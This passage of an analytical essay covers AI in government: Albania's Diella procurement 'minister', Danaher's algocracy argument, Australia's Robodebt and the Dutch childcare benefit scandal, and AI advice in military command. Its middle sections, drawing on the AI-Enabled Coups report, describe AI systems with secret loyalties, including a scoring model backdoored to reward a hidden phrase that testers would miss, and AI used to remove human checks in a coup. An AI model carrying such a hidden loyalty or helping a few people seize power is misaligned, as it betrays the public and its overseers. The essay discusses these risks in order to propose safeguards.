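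Prime Minister Edi Rama announced Diella's promotion to minister on 11 September 2025. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Diella would be "in charge of overseeing all public procurement contracts" and that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Many journalists took this to mean that Diella would choose the winners, a much greater power than oversight, though the government planned to hand over the work gradually. Nearly a year later, the government had still not fully explained what Diella would do.

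Rama argued for the appointment by saying that software can't be bribed or threatened and has no relatives to favour. He told reporters that "she has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania", according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025).

President Bajram Begaj's decrees on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Rama therefore used his speaking time in parliament to show a video of Diella giving a speech, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports. Opposition MPs banged on their desks, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. The actress who had lent the assistant her face and voice later sued, saying nobody had asked her about the minister. The government called her lawsuit "meaningless", Tirana Times reports.

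### The constitutional challenge

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any law provided for. The court considered the case in May 2026, rejected it by a majority on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November.

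The majority left open whether an AI system may be a minister. It held that the disputed passages applied to one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would review a law. It also held that the MPs could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not identified any of their own powers that the decrees infringed.

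The court did, however, describe Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and found nothing in the decrees that made it a member of the cabinet, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The government won partly because Diella is not legally a minister. Two judges dissented. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that they argued a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting software as one is more than a matter of image.

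The court also ruled that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official who holds the power by law remains responsible for whatever the tool does. Public bodies that use AI need a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

Albania had few such rules. In December 2025 two Albanian organisations, the human rights group KShH and the research centre SCiDEV, reviewed the state's guidance on AI. They found that it gave technical advice but imposed no clear legal duties, and provided no mechanism for supervising high-risk systems or holding anyone responsible for them (KShH and SCiDEV, 2025).

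### The investigation of AKSHI

While the court case went on, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, accuses AKSHI's former director and her deputy of rigging tenders in favour of certain companies. In March 2026 the investigation covered 12 tenders, according to NOA's *SPAK vijon hetimet për tenderat e AKSHI-t* (2026). By September it covered 19, with a combined budget of about €59 million, according to the Greek news site Newsit.

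SPAK also accuses two businessmen of using threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur's kidnappers threatened in 2025 to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, reported this allegation, and IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises its investigation. Prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused by August 2026, and one of the businessmen denies the charges through his lawyer.

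Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* reports that Rama has defended AKSHI by saying its online services ended the queues at government offices and cut costs for families and businesses. That may well be true, but an agency can provide good services and still rig its purchases. The government has also said that Diella's decisions will be auditable.

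Even if every charge fails, AKSHI has a conflict of interest. It both buys and builds computer systems, so it could end up designing the software that supervises tenders, including its own.

### Which powers Diella has

Delina Ibrahimaj, the minister for the economy and innovation, set a target to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. She spoke at the signing of an agreement for UNOPS, a United Nations agency, to support Albania's central purchasing body for six months. The announcement is undated, but UNOPS was still helping in November 2026, so she probably spoke that year and meant autumn 2027.

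In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and said Albania was ready to start building the electronic system for it. AI would support every stage, but people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The plan was much more cautious than the promise many people had heard a year earlier.

At the same event, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which would join Diella and focus on some procurement steps. He also said that anyone with doubts could check the process manually, page by page, instead of having to trust "Diella's screen", Albeu reports.

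| Function | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Answering questions on e-Albania | In use |
| Appearing in speeches and video messages | In use |
| Keeping a virtual file on each company, drawn from over 40 public registers | Announced |
| Analysing risks and preparing tender documents | Announced |
| Supervising specifications, budget limits and the evaluation of bids | Announced |
| Gjoni's work on procurement | Announced, with few details |

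The government has published nothing showing that Diella has scored a bid or chosen a winner. In November, after the ruling, the news outlet 24 ore still called Diella a minister when it reported a video message in which the avatar presented the new procurement model (*Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

Rama also claimed that Albanian procurement was already improving. He said that contracts negotiated without open competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the last full year, and that 23% of contracts in 2025 had attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. If these figures are right, Albania achieved them before it used AI to run tenders. They would not reveal the kind of rigging that SPAK alleges, since several companies can bid in a tender whose rules favour one of them.

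### How officials decide a tender

Suppose a ministry wants to buy 1,000 laptops. An official first writes the specification, which describes what the ministry needs, and sets a maximum price. She can favour one company, for instance by requiring a combination of weight and screen size that only its model has. Software could compare the draft with earlier tenders and flag a requirement that only one supplier can meet. Someone would still have to judge whether the requirement was justified, as it might be if the laptops were for soldiers.

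She also sets the criteria for who may bid and how the ministry will score the bids. Suppose company A offers laptops at €500 each within 60 days, and company B offers them at €600 each within 20 days. In each category, the better bid gets full marks and the other gets a proportional share. If price counts for 90 points and speed for 10, A wins by 93.3 to 85. If price counts for 60 and speed for 40, B wins by 90 to 73.3, and the ministry pays €100,000 more.

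A computer would do the arithmetic correctly both times, but an official who could guess each company's offer could pick the winner by picking the weights. In this example, any weight below 80 for price gives the contract to B. Software could flag unusual weights, but it would have no information about how urgently the ministry needs laptops unless someone entered it.

Scoring is the easiest stage to automate. A program linked to the public registers could check that a company exists and has paid its taxes, which would save honest bidders a lot of paperwork. It could also calculate scores for price and delivery time. Judging quality is harder. If the ministry asks for a plan to train its staff, a language model could mark the plans, but someone has to write the marking instructions, and bidders will learn which answers score well. Some may try to deceive the model, as the journalists did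 when they showed forged board minutes to the vending machine's agents.

A committee could still approve the model's scores, but automation bias may sway its members. They also have a reason to defer if disagreeing with an "incorruptible" system looks suspicious.

Finally, a company that loses a tender can complain to the ministry and then appeal to the Public Procurement Commission. Software could help the commission find similar cases, or warn prosecutors when several companies withdraw their appeals at once, but it can't protect a businessman from threats. SPAK says suspects forced companies to withdraw appeals that could have changed which bid ranked first, according to Tirana Times.

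The allegations against AKSHI concern the criteria as well as the appeals. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors suspect the two officials of favouring companies through criteria they set unlawfully. Software can flag problems at both stages, but a person has to act on them. If Albania automated only the scoring, people who wanted to cheat would have more reason to influence those who write the specifications, set the weights or configure the software.

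### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Suppose instead that the software always found the bid that gave the public the best value. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that relying on it could still be wrong. He used "algocracy" to mean government that depends on algorithms to make or shape its decisions.

A decision is legitimate, roughly, if people have good reason to accept it even when it goes against them. Danaher argued that good results don't make a decision legitimate unless citizens can also understand the procedure and take part in it. Many algorithms are too complex for most people to follow, sometimes including the officials who use them. As governments rely on them more, citizens have fewer chances to understand and influence public decisions, which may lose legitimacy even as they get better.

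Danaher modelled this on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by experts. Estlund accepted that some people may know better than others what a government should do, but he denied that this gives them a right to rule, because other people could reasonably reject their claim to know better. Danaher replaced the experts with algorithms. He set aside the common worry that governments collect data without people's knowledge, since telling people about the collection wouldn't help them understand what the algorithm did with the data.

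Danaher doubted there was a good solution. Citizens could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they might have to accept worse results. They could instead try to accommodate algorithms, for instance by having a human review each decision, but a reviewer who can't follow the algorithm may add little.

How far this applies to tenders depends on the software. Anyone with a calculator can check the laptop scores, so automating them would hardly reduce public understanding. But if a language model gives a training plan 31 points out of 40, the losing company will find that score much harder to check. The model can give reasons for the score, but they may not be what led to it.

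The manual checking Rama has promised could meet part of Danaher's concern. If it only lets a company read every page, the company will know which documents the system received but not why its bid lost. To challenge a score, the company would also need to see the instructions given to the model and run the same bids through it again. The government hasn't said whether companies will be able to do either.

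### Whether corrupt officials are any more open

A supporter of Diella can reply that corrupt officials are no easier to understand than Diella. If a committee chooses the winner in return for a bribe, the reasons it publishes are false, and losing bidders can't take part in a decision that officials made privately with a competitor. The public gets neither a fair procedure nor a good result, and software would at least keep a record of each step.

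This reply is strong where software applies published rules to reliable records. Citizens who never had a procedure they could follow can't lose one to an algorithm. But the reply depends on the software replacing the corrupt official. If she still sets the criteria, the software may only make her choice look impartial, which would be worse for the public than an obviously suspicious decision by a committee.

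Human corruption can also be easier to expose than it looks. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors have searched homes and examined digital devices, and participants in a scheme sometimes testify against one another. Prosecutors could investigate whoever configured a scoring system in the same way, but only if they could find out who had changed it and when. A record of those changes, kept by someone other than the agency that makes them, would do more to keep tenders honest than giving Diella the title of minister.

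Danaher's argument therefore seems right about judgements of quality but weak when applied to checks and sums. It also gives a reason for people to set the specifications and criteria, even where AI would write better ones. A ministry deciding whether to pay €100,000 more to get its laptops 40 days sooner is choosing how to spend public money, and voters can hold a minister to account for that choice.

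### Officials who can say no

Software might also replace honest officials, who can refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, treats such refusals as an important check on power. It came out in April 2025, five months before Diella's promotion, and covers how a small group could use AI to take over a state. The report is not about Albania, and it concerns AI systems that are much more capable than Diella and could do the work of soldiers and officials.

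A leader who wants to cancel an election needs civil servants as well as police and soldiers, and any of them can refuse, resign or warn a journalist. In August 1991, for example, the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove that check. As in gradual disempowerment, the state would depend less on its people, but a coup is a deliberate act by a few people and could happen much faster.

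The same check works on a small scale in a procurement office. Suppose a minister can steer a contract to a friend only if ten officials go along with it, and each has a 10% chance of reporting him. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports him is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If software does the work of eight of them, the chance falls to 19%. Both figures could be too high, since frightened officials may all keep quiet for the same reason, but there would still be fewer officials who could report the minister.

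### Three ways AI could serve a few people

Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that obey them rather than the law or the institution, a danger they call singular loyalty. Such loyalty can be open. The Albanian decrees put Prime Minister Rama in charge of running Diella, and Startmag reports that he jokingly called it his daughter and stressed its loyalty. There is no evidence that he has used it to influence a tender. But a system that served every ministry and answered to the prime minister would need clear rules about which of his instructions to refuse.

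An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve everyone while covertly working for whoever tampered with it. A programmer might train a scoring model to add points whenever a bid contains a certain ordinary phrase, and tell one company the phrase. Testers who didn't know the phrase would see normal scores. The report mainly covers more ambitious versions, in which AI systems help build their successors and pass the loyalty on to them.

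Exclusive access to powerful AI could let a few people plan, persuade or hack far better than anyone who tried to stop them. In procurement, a ministry might use a model to search 40 registers for faults in a bid, while the losing company and the state's auditors worked by hand. The ministry could find a technical reason to exclude almost anyone, and the auditors would struggle to show that it had applied the rules more strictly to some companies than to others.

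### Objections and safeguards

Human refusal is an unreliable check, since people have obeyed terrible orders throughout history. If SPAK's allegations are true, senior AKSHI officials joined the scheme rather than resisting it. Officials can also refuse for bad reasons. Civil servants who profit from corruption may obstruct a government elected on a promise to fight it, and voters might welcome software that carried out the reforms.

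An AI system built to follow procurement law might also reject an illegal specification that a nervous clerk would sign, because it has no family to threaten or pension to lose. To make use of this possibility, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments set rules requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts test the systems for secret loyalties. They also recommend security strong enough to prevent tampering, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions so that none can dominate the others.

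These safeguards answer the objection only if the leader can't switch them off. Whoever controls an AI system can rewrite its instructions more easily than they could change a clerk's conscience. Requiring two independent institutions to agree to any change would therefore give more protection than a promise from one.

Diella is far from capable of carrying out a coup, and a tool for scoring laptop bids would not make one much easier. Smaller versions of the safeguards would still suit a tender system. The government could require the state auditor to approve any change to the scoring, and give auditors their own copy of the model. The auditors could then enter the same bid under different company names to see whether the scores changed. This test would catch a model that favoured a particular name, but would probably miss one that responded to a secret phrase. A system that refused to draft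 an illegal specification should also notify the auditors, because the official could still write it herself.

### Control over Albania's tenders

People kept the ability to set and change goals. Diella sets no goals for procurement, and the government could drop Diella's title without disrupting any tenders.

If the charges are true, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting had failed earlier, because AKSHI kept awarding rigged contracts while official figures improved. Prosecutors eventually noticed, but there are no reports that Diella helped them, and it could not have blocked a contract.

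So far, AI has not demonstrably increased Albania's capacity to handle tenders. The planned system could check far more bids than officials can, but the state would also need auditors with the skill and authority to question its results.

The charges also describe human subordinates whose goals did not fit the group's, which is a failure of the fourth condition. Software could reduce the number of officials able to take bribes. Whether it would serve the public better depends on who can alter it, which the government has not yet explained.

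## Welfare debt systems that governments were slow to stop

Diella has not yet decided a tender, so nobody knows how quickly Albania's government would correct it if it went wrong. Australia and the Netherlands have already had automated systems go wrong. Australia used one, known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. The Dutch tax administration used one to pick out suspicious claims for childcare allowance. In both countries, officials kept pursuing innocent people for years after colleagues had warned them. Public inquiries later questioned those officials and read their emails, so there is a good record of who knew what and when.

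### How averaging created false debts

Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's report. The tax office had only each person's total earnings for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services divided that total by 26 and compared the result with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly, and it demanded money from anyone who couldn't.

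Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and earns nothing in the second. She claims benefits for the 13 fortnights without work and truthfully reports no income. The system assumes that she earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

The size of her false debt depends on the benefit rules. If a hypothetical benefit paid A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her payment by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, she would seem to owe A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

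Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but almost no recipient with earnings did, according to Professor Peter Whiteford's analysis of government data, summarised in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Students were especially exposed to averaging errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, so their months of study and work often fall in the same tax year, as Whiteford explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

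The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people had to look for payslips several years old.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021 and recorded that the government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence emerged that senior officials had known about the legal problem.

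### What Australian officials knew

Most of that evidence came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The Attorney-General's Department wrote a detailed summary of its report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released under freedom-of-information law.

Compliance staff at Human Services came up with the idea and set it out in a June 2014 minute. They thought the law already allowed it because one provision permitted averaging in specific circumstances. They weren't lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at that point that the plan was unlawful. The department had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually when the recipient agreed and other evidence suggested a regular income.

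Lawyers at Social Services, the separate department responsible for welfare law, advised in November 2014 that the plan did not comply with the legislation. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that there is no evidence anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But Human Services found in its own analysis that year that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand.

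In January 2015 Social Services told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law. Human Services removed the references to averaging from its brief but kept the plan. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it as a budget measure.

The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question about the contradictory legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigated six people, cleared him and three others of corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

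More warnings followed once the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in 2016 that the process didn't collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, who failed to engage with her concerns, according to the Royal Commission. By then newspapers were reporting many complaints. The department had never obtained legal advice on averaging for the scheme, and an acting head of the department had just asked for it. The Royal Commission found that Campbell ordered staff to stop preparing a response to that request because she was worried that the Commonwealth Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. Campbell was among the four people later cleared of corrupt conduct.

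The Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. That report helped the system survive. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

By July 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. He did not order a comprehensive review. The government continued to use averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of it were unlawful.

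### A Dutch risk model and an all-or-nothing rule

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards childcare costs and pay the rest themselves. The tax administration pays the allowance in advance, and in the early years it often checked claims long afterwards. In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect other Dutch benefits. Politicians demanded tougher action, and the tax administration began checking more applications before it paid.

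The Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which childcare benefit applications to check, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and used several dozen indicators to pick out new ones that looked suspect. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was improper and discriminatory, at least between March 2016 and October 2018.

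Officials checked the applications that the model selected, asking for more documents and treating small errors as signs of fraud. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childcare organisations, and the tax administration then stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used them, sometimes without warning. Officials talked of an "80/20" approach, meaning they accepted that perhaps a fifth of the parents would be innocent, though they had no figures to support that ratio.

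The greatest harm came from the repayment rule. If a parent received €10,000 but couldn't show that she had paid the last tenth of her own contribution, the tax administration reclaimed all €10,000, which she had already spent on childcare. It could have reduced her allowance by a tenth and reclaimed €1,000 instead. A missing signature could also lead to a demand for the full amount. Parents on low incomes received the largest allowances, so they also faced the largest demands.

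Parents who couldn't repay could normally ask for instalments they could afford. But if officials decided that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, she had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or about €417 a month on a debt of €10,000. If she missed payments, the state could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Officials applied this label to roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019. A later random check suggested that the label was unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020, often because nobody had recorded a proper reason.

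### Ten years of Dutch warnings

The tax administration chose the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, after asking the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, what the law required. The State Advocate recommended assessing each case and allowing smaller repayments, but called the strict reading of the law "arguable". The tax administration argued for the strict reading in court and won.

| Date | Warning | Response |
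|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Social affairs officials call full repayment a harsh penalty for uninformed parents | The rule stays |
| Late 2014 | Tax officials propose reclaiming only the unpaid contribution | Social affairs officials oppose a change, and ministers let the matter drop |
| March 2017 | A technical coordinator at the tax administration recommends compensating one group of parents | Managers decide against it |
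| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman recommends compensating the same group | Parents receive apologies only after individual investigation, and must apply for damages themselves |
| June 2019 | The responsible minister, Menno Snel, learns that officials wrongly treated these parents as potential fraudsters | He waits for an advisory committee, and compensation begins late in the year |

A month after the Ombudsman's report, Snel's predecessor, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later told the inquiry that this answer had been idiotic.

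The courts made the rule harder to change. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it for years, and officials then argued that the law left them no choice. A law professor told the inquiry that the judges would probably have accepted a milder rule if the tax administration had adopted one early, though another expert was more doubtful. In October 2019 the court changed its interpretation of the same legislation, and the government introduced proportionate repayment that December.

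The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had done parents an unprecedented injustice and breached basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned in January 2021 as a gesture of responsibility, according to Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). However, Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and led the next government.

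### Why the policies lasted

Both governments were already relying on the savings. Australian ministers had included them in the budget, and the department couldn't deliver them without income averaging. The Dutch tax administration received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered that amount every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. Managers ran the benefits department on that basis until 2019. A manager who admitted that many of the debts were false would therefore have had to find the money elsewhere.

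Recovered money was also a poor proxy for accuracy, because a false debt can bring in as much as a real one. In early 2017 the Australian department defended its letters by pointing out that about 80% of them had led to a debt. But the system could create a debt simply because someone didn't reply, so that figure didn't show how many people owed anything. In a 2015 trial involving 2,600 people, about 60% had not responded to the department's attempts to contact them.

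Shifting the burden of proof onto welfare recipients saved the government work and hid its mistakes. Officials no longer had to establish what a person had earned, because the person had to prove the officials wrong. People who had moved house, fallen ill or lost their payslips could look just like people who had cheated. Dutch parents faced a similar problem when officials gave unclear reasons for decisions and took far too long to consider objections.

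Appeals could have exposed the pattern, but officials dealt with them one at a time. An Australian tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal's first-level decisions didn't bind the department in other cases, so it could cancel one person's debt and keep sending letters to everyone else. Dutch ministers likewise treated each group of parents as an isolated incident, and rarely told their successors about earlier incidents.

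In each country, responsibility was also split between a ministry that made the rules and another body that applied them. Dutch tax officials thought only the social affairs ministry could change the law, while the social affairs minister referred questions about repayments back to the finance ministry. Australia's Social Services department had the legal expertise to stop the scheme, but Human Services had the minister's support and was reluctant to share information.

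### How much automation had to do with it

Robodebt did not use machine learning. Its central calculation was a division by 26, which people chose to rely on, hid from Cabinet and defended in public. Staff ran the first version by hand from July 2015, a year before the online system opened, and the department's use of averaging had already risen dramatically by then. The decisive change was that officials stopped requiring evidence that a person's income was regular.

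Adding people later did not fix the scheme either. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. In 2017 Tudge required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The department kept raising unlawful debts for more than two years after that, because staff still followed the same rule.

Automation made the policy easier to apply to hundreds of thousands of people. An officer who had to phone the woman's employer would have learned that she had left halfway through the year, and might have refused to raise the debt. When a system sends the letter automatically, nobody makes that call. But the loss of staff who might object explains only part of what happened, since Taylor and others did object and their superiors carried on. As with Albania's procurement officials, staff need both the chance to object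 and someone with authority who will listen.

The Dutch model deserves more of the blame than Australia's arithmetic, because it put people under suspicion partly because of their nationality. It is uncertain how much of the total harm the model caused, since the parliamentary inquiry did not investigate risk profiles and the anti-fraud team selected many parents through their childcare organisation. The all-or-nothing rule also predated the tougher checks of 2013 by four years. An unbiased model would have spread the harm more fairly, but under that rule a parent with a missing signature would still have lost a year's allowance.

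These cases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes institutions unable to correct themselves, because they show that institutions can lose that ability without AI. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that people can lose control through technology far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. The cases also suggest that a cleverer adviser would not have prevented either government's failure. Australian officials had correct legal advice before the scheme began, and Dutch officials had a workable alternative in 2009. They could have ignored the same advice from an AI.

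AI could still make a similar failure harder to expose, because few people can follow a complex algorithm, as Danaher warned. Journalists, lawyers and recipients repeatedly explained what was wrong with Australia's averaging. Dutch parents would have seen only a request for more documents, and how the model used nationality was established only when a regulator investigated. Australia took more than four years to abandon a mistake that was easy to understand, so a government that didn't understand its own system might take longer.

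### What changed afterwards

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including telling Cabinet whether a proposal needs new legislation, attaching the legal advice, and requiring officials to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission considered these sufficient to prevent the kind of corrupt conduct it had found. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

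Those changes would make it harder to hide a legal problem, but they don't address automation itself. The Royal Commission proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and algorithms and a clear way to seek a review. It also proposed a body to audit the systems. The government opened a consultation on such a framework in November 2024. It has also replaced the appeals tribunal and revived the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that could notice when many appeals have the same cause. Holmes was cautious about how much any of this could achieve. She thought it would depend on the will of the government of the day, because ministers set the culture in which officials work.

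The Netherlands changed the repayment rule in 2019 and added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020. Parliament had considered such a clause 15 years earlier, but the government at the time argued that the benefits system had to work like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined anti-fraud policy more broadly.

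Repairing the damage has been much slower than changing the law. The government promised affected families at least €30,000 each, but many were still waiting for effective compensation in February 2024, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). One couple were still trying to get their children back from foster care.

### Control over the two welfare systems

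Both governments could have changed their goals at any time, and no machine prevented them. But in Australia, officials hid the policy's central feature from Cabinet, so its members did not really choose the policy they approved.

The cycle broke down mainly between sensing and deciding. Staff, lawyers, courts and ombudsmen all noticed signs of trouble, but the information either didn't reach the people who could act or reached them as separate complaints.

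Dutch officials had the least capacity to act differently, and had only one response to both large frauds and small mistakes. Australian officials had alternatives, since their staff knew how to calculate a debt properly, but doing so took time and would have brought in less money.

The departments' goals had drifted furthest from the public's. A welfare system exists to pay people what they are entitled to, but both departments had strong reasons to recover as much money as they could. The people who finally corrected them were mostly outsiders, including journalists, lawyers, members of parliament and welfare recipients.

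## AI advice in military command and decisions about war

Australia and the Netherlands were slow to correct their welfare systems, but they could refund the money. A government that starts a war on bad advice can't take the decision back, and it may have only minutes to notice the mistake. Armed forces already use AI to plan supplies and analyse intelligence, and some officers consult chatbots about how to lead. Nuclear-armed states say that people will make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, but those people may still rely on AI for information and options.

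### A general and his chatbot

In October 2025 Major General William "Hank" Taylor told journalists at a US Army convention that "Chat and I are really close lately", DefenseScoop reported. He had become acting commander of the Eighth Army, the US Army's force in South Korea, that August (Choi, 2025, *Eighth Army transitions acting commanding general role*). He named no product in his answer (U.S. Forces Korea, 2025, *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript*), though some news outlets took "Chat" to mean ChatGPT.

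When a reporter asked Taylor what questions he put to chatbots, he replied that he had been working on individual decision-making with his soldiers. He was trying to "build models to help all of us" with personal decisions that also affect the organisation and its readiness. He had earlier described using AI to write weekly reports, plan supplies and predict events from intelligence, and said that prediction excited him most. He wanted to make decisions "not faster, but at the right time".

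An Eighth Army spokesman later said that Taylor had used AI tools only to learn and explore, not for personnel, operational or command decisions, according to The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*. Taylor had tried both public tools and models that Army headquarters had approved. The Army didn't say whether he had meant ChatGPT.

These accounts are compatible if Taylor asked for general guidance, such as a checklist for making hard choices. Nobody has published his questions or the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot ever changed one of his decisions. The case is weak evidence that AI influences command, though it shows that a senior officer felt comfortable describing a chatbot as a close adviser.

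An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that AI can't replace a commander's staff, and that commanders who use it mainly for personnel matters make subordinates think they are not a priority. A staff also has a practical advantage, because an officer who has just visited a battalion can tell the general that it's exhausted, while a chatbot can't take this into account unless someone tells it.

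### Where advice enters a decision

Officers often describe decisions using the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed from his study of air combat. Suppose a commander sees six aircraft flying towards the border on radar. She observes them, then orients herself by working out whether this could be an exercise, a navigation error or an attack. She decides on a response, such as sending up fighters, and acts by giving the order. When the approaching pilots react, she starts the cycle again.

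Chin and colleagues' cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is similar to Boyd's, but Boyd made orientation a separate step and considered it the most important. A commander who expects an attack will notice different things on the radar and consider different responses from one who expects an exercise.

AI can contribute to the first three steps without giving any orders. Software might choose which of a thousand radar tracks to show the commander. A language model might then summarise the intelligence, rate an attack as likely and draft three responses. If it has mistaken an exercise for an attack, all three may suit an attack that isn't happening. Requiring a human to give the order would not correct the mistake.

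### Erskine and Miller's argument

In *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Erskine and Miller (2024) predicted that AI would soon influence decisions to start wars. They develop the argument in *Computer says, “war”?* (2026), the introduction to a collection of academic articles. Most research and diplomacy on military AI concerns weapons and the choice of targets during a war, but Erskine and Miller are more concerned with a government's earlier decision about whether to fight.

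AI could contribute to war in two ways. In automated self-defence, a machine acts without waiting for a person, so a clash between two countries' underwater drones might escalate before either government knew about it. In decision support, AI supplies predictions and recommendations, and people keep the authority to decide. But a prediction that a neighbour will invade within days makes some options look reckless and others urgent.

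Erskine and Miller expect leaders to defer to AI partly because of automation bias. They add that fluent language can make a model's answer look like careful moral judgement. Leaders may also feel less responsible for a war if they can attribute the decision to a machine. Faster decisions make these problems worse because people have less time to question the advice.

According to Erskine and Miller's summary of the collection, Logan observes that governments produce documents when they deliberate about war, and that investigators can later use them to hold people to account. The inquiries into the Australian and Dutch welfare systems depended on similar records. If ministers relied on an AI's assessment that nobody could reconstruct, a later inquiry would find it harder to establish why they went to war.

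Erskine and Miller call direct AI contributions to decisions about war "imminent and inevitable", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They point to AI tools that contractors have reportedly tested for predicting attacks, and to agreements that give American defence and intelligence agencies access to commercial language models. These tests and agreements make such advice likely, but they don't show that it has influenced a decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller accept that their proposal is speculative.

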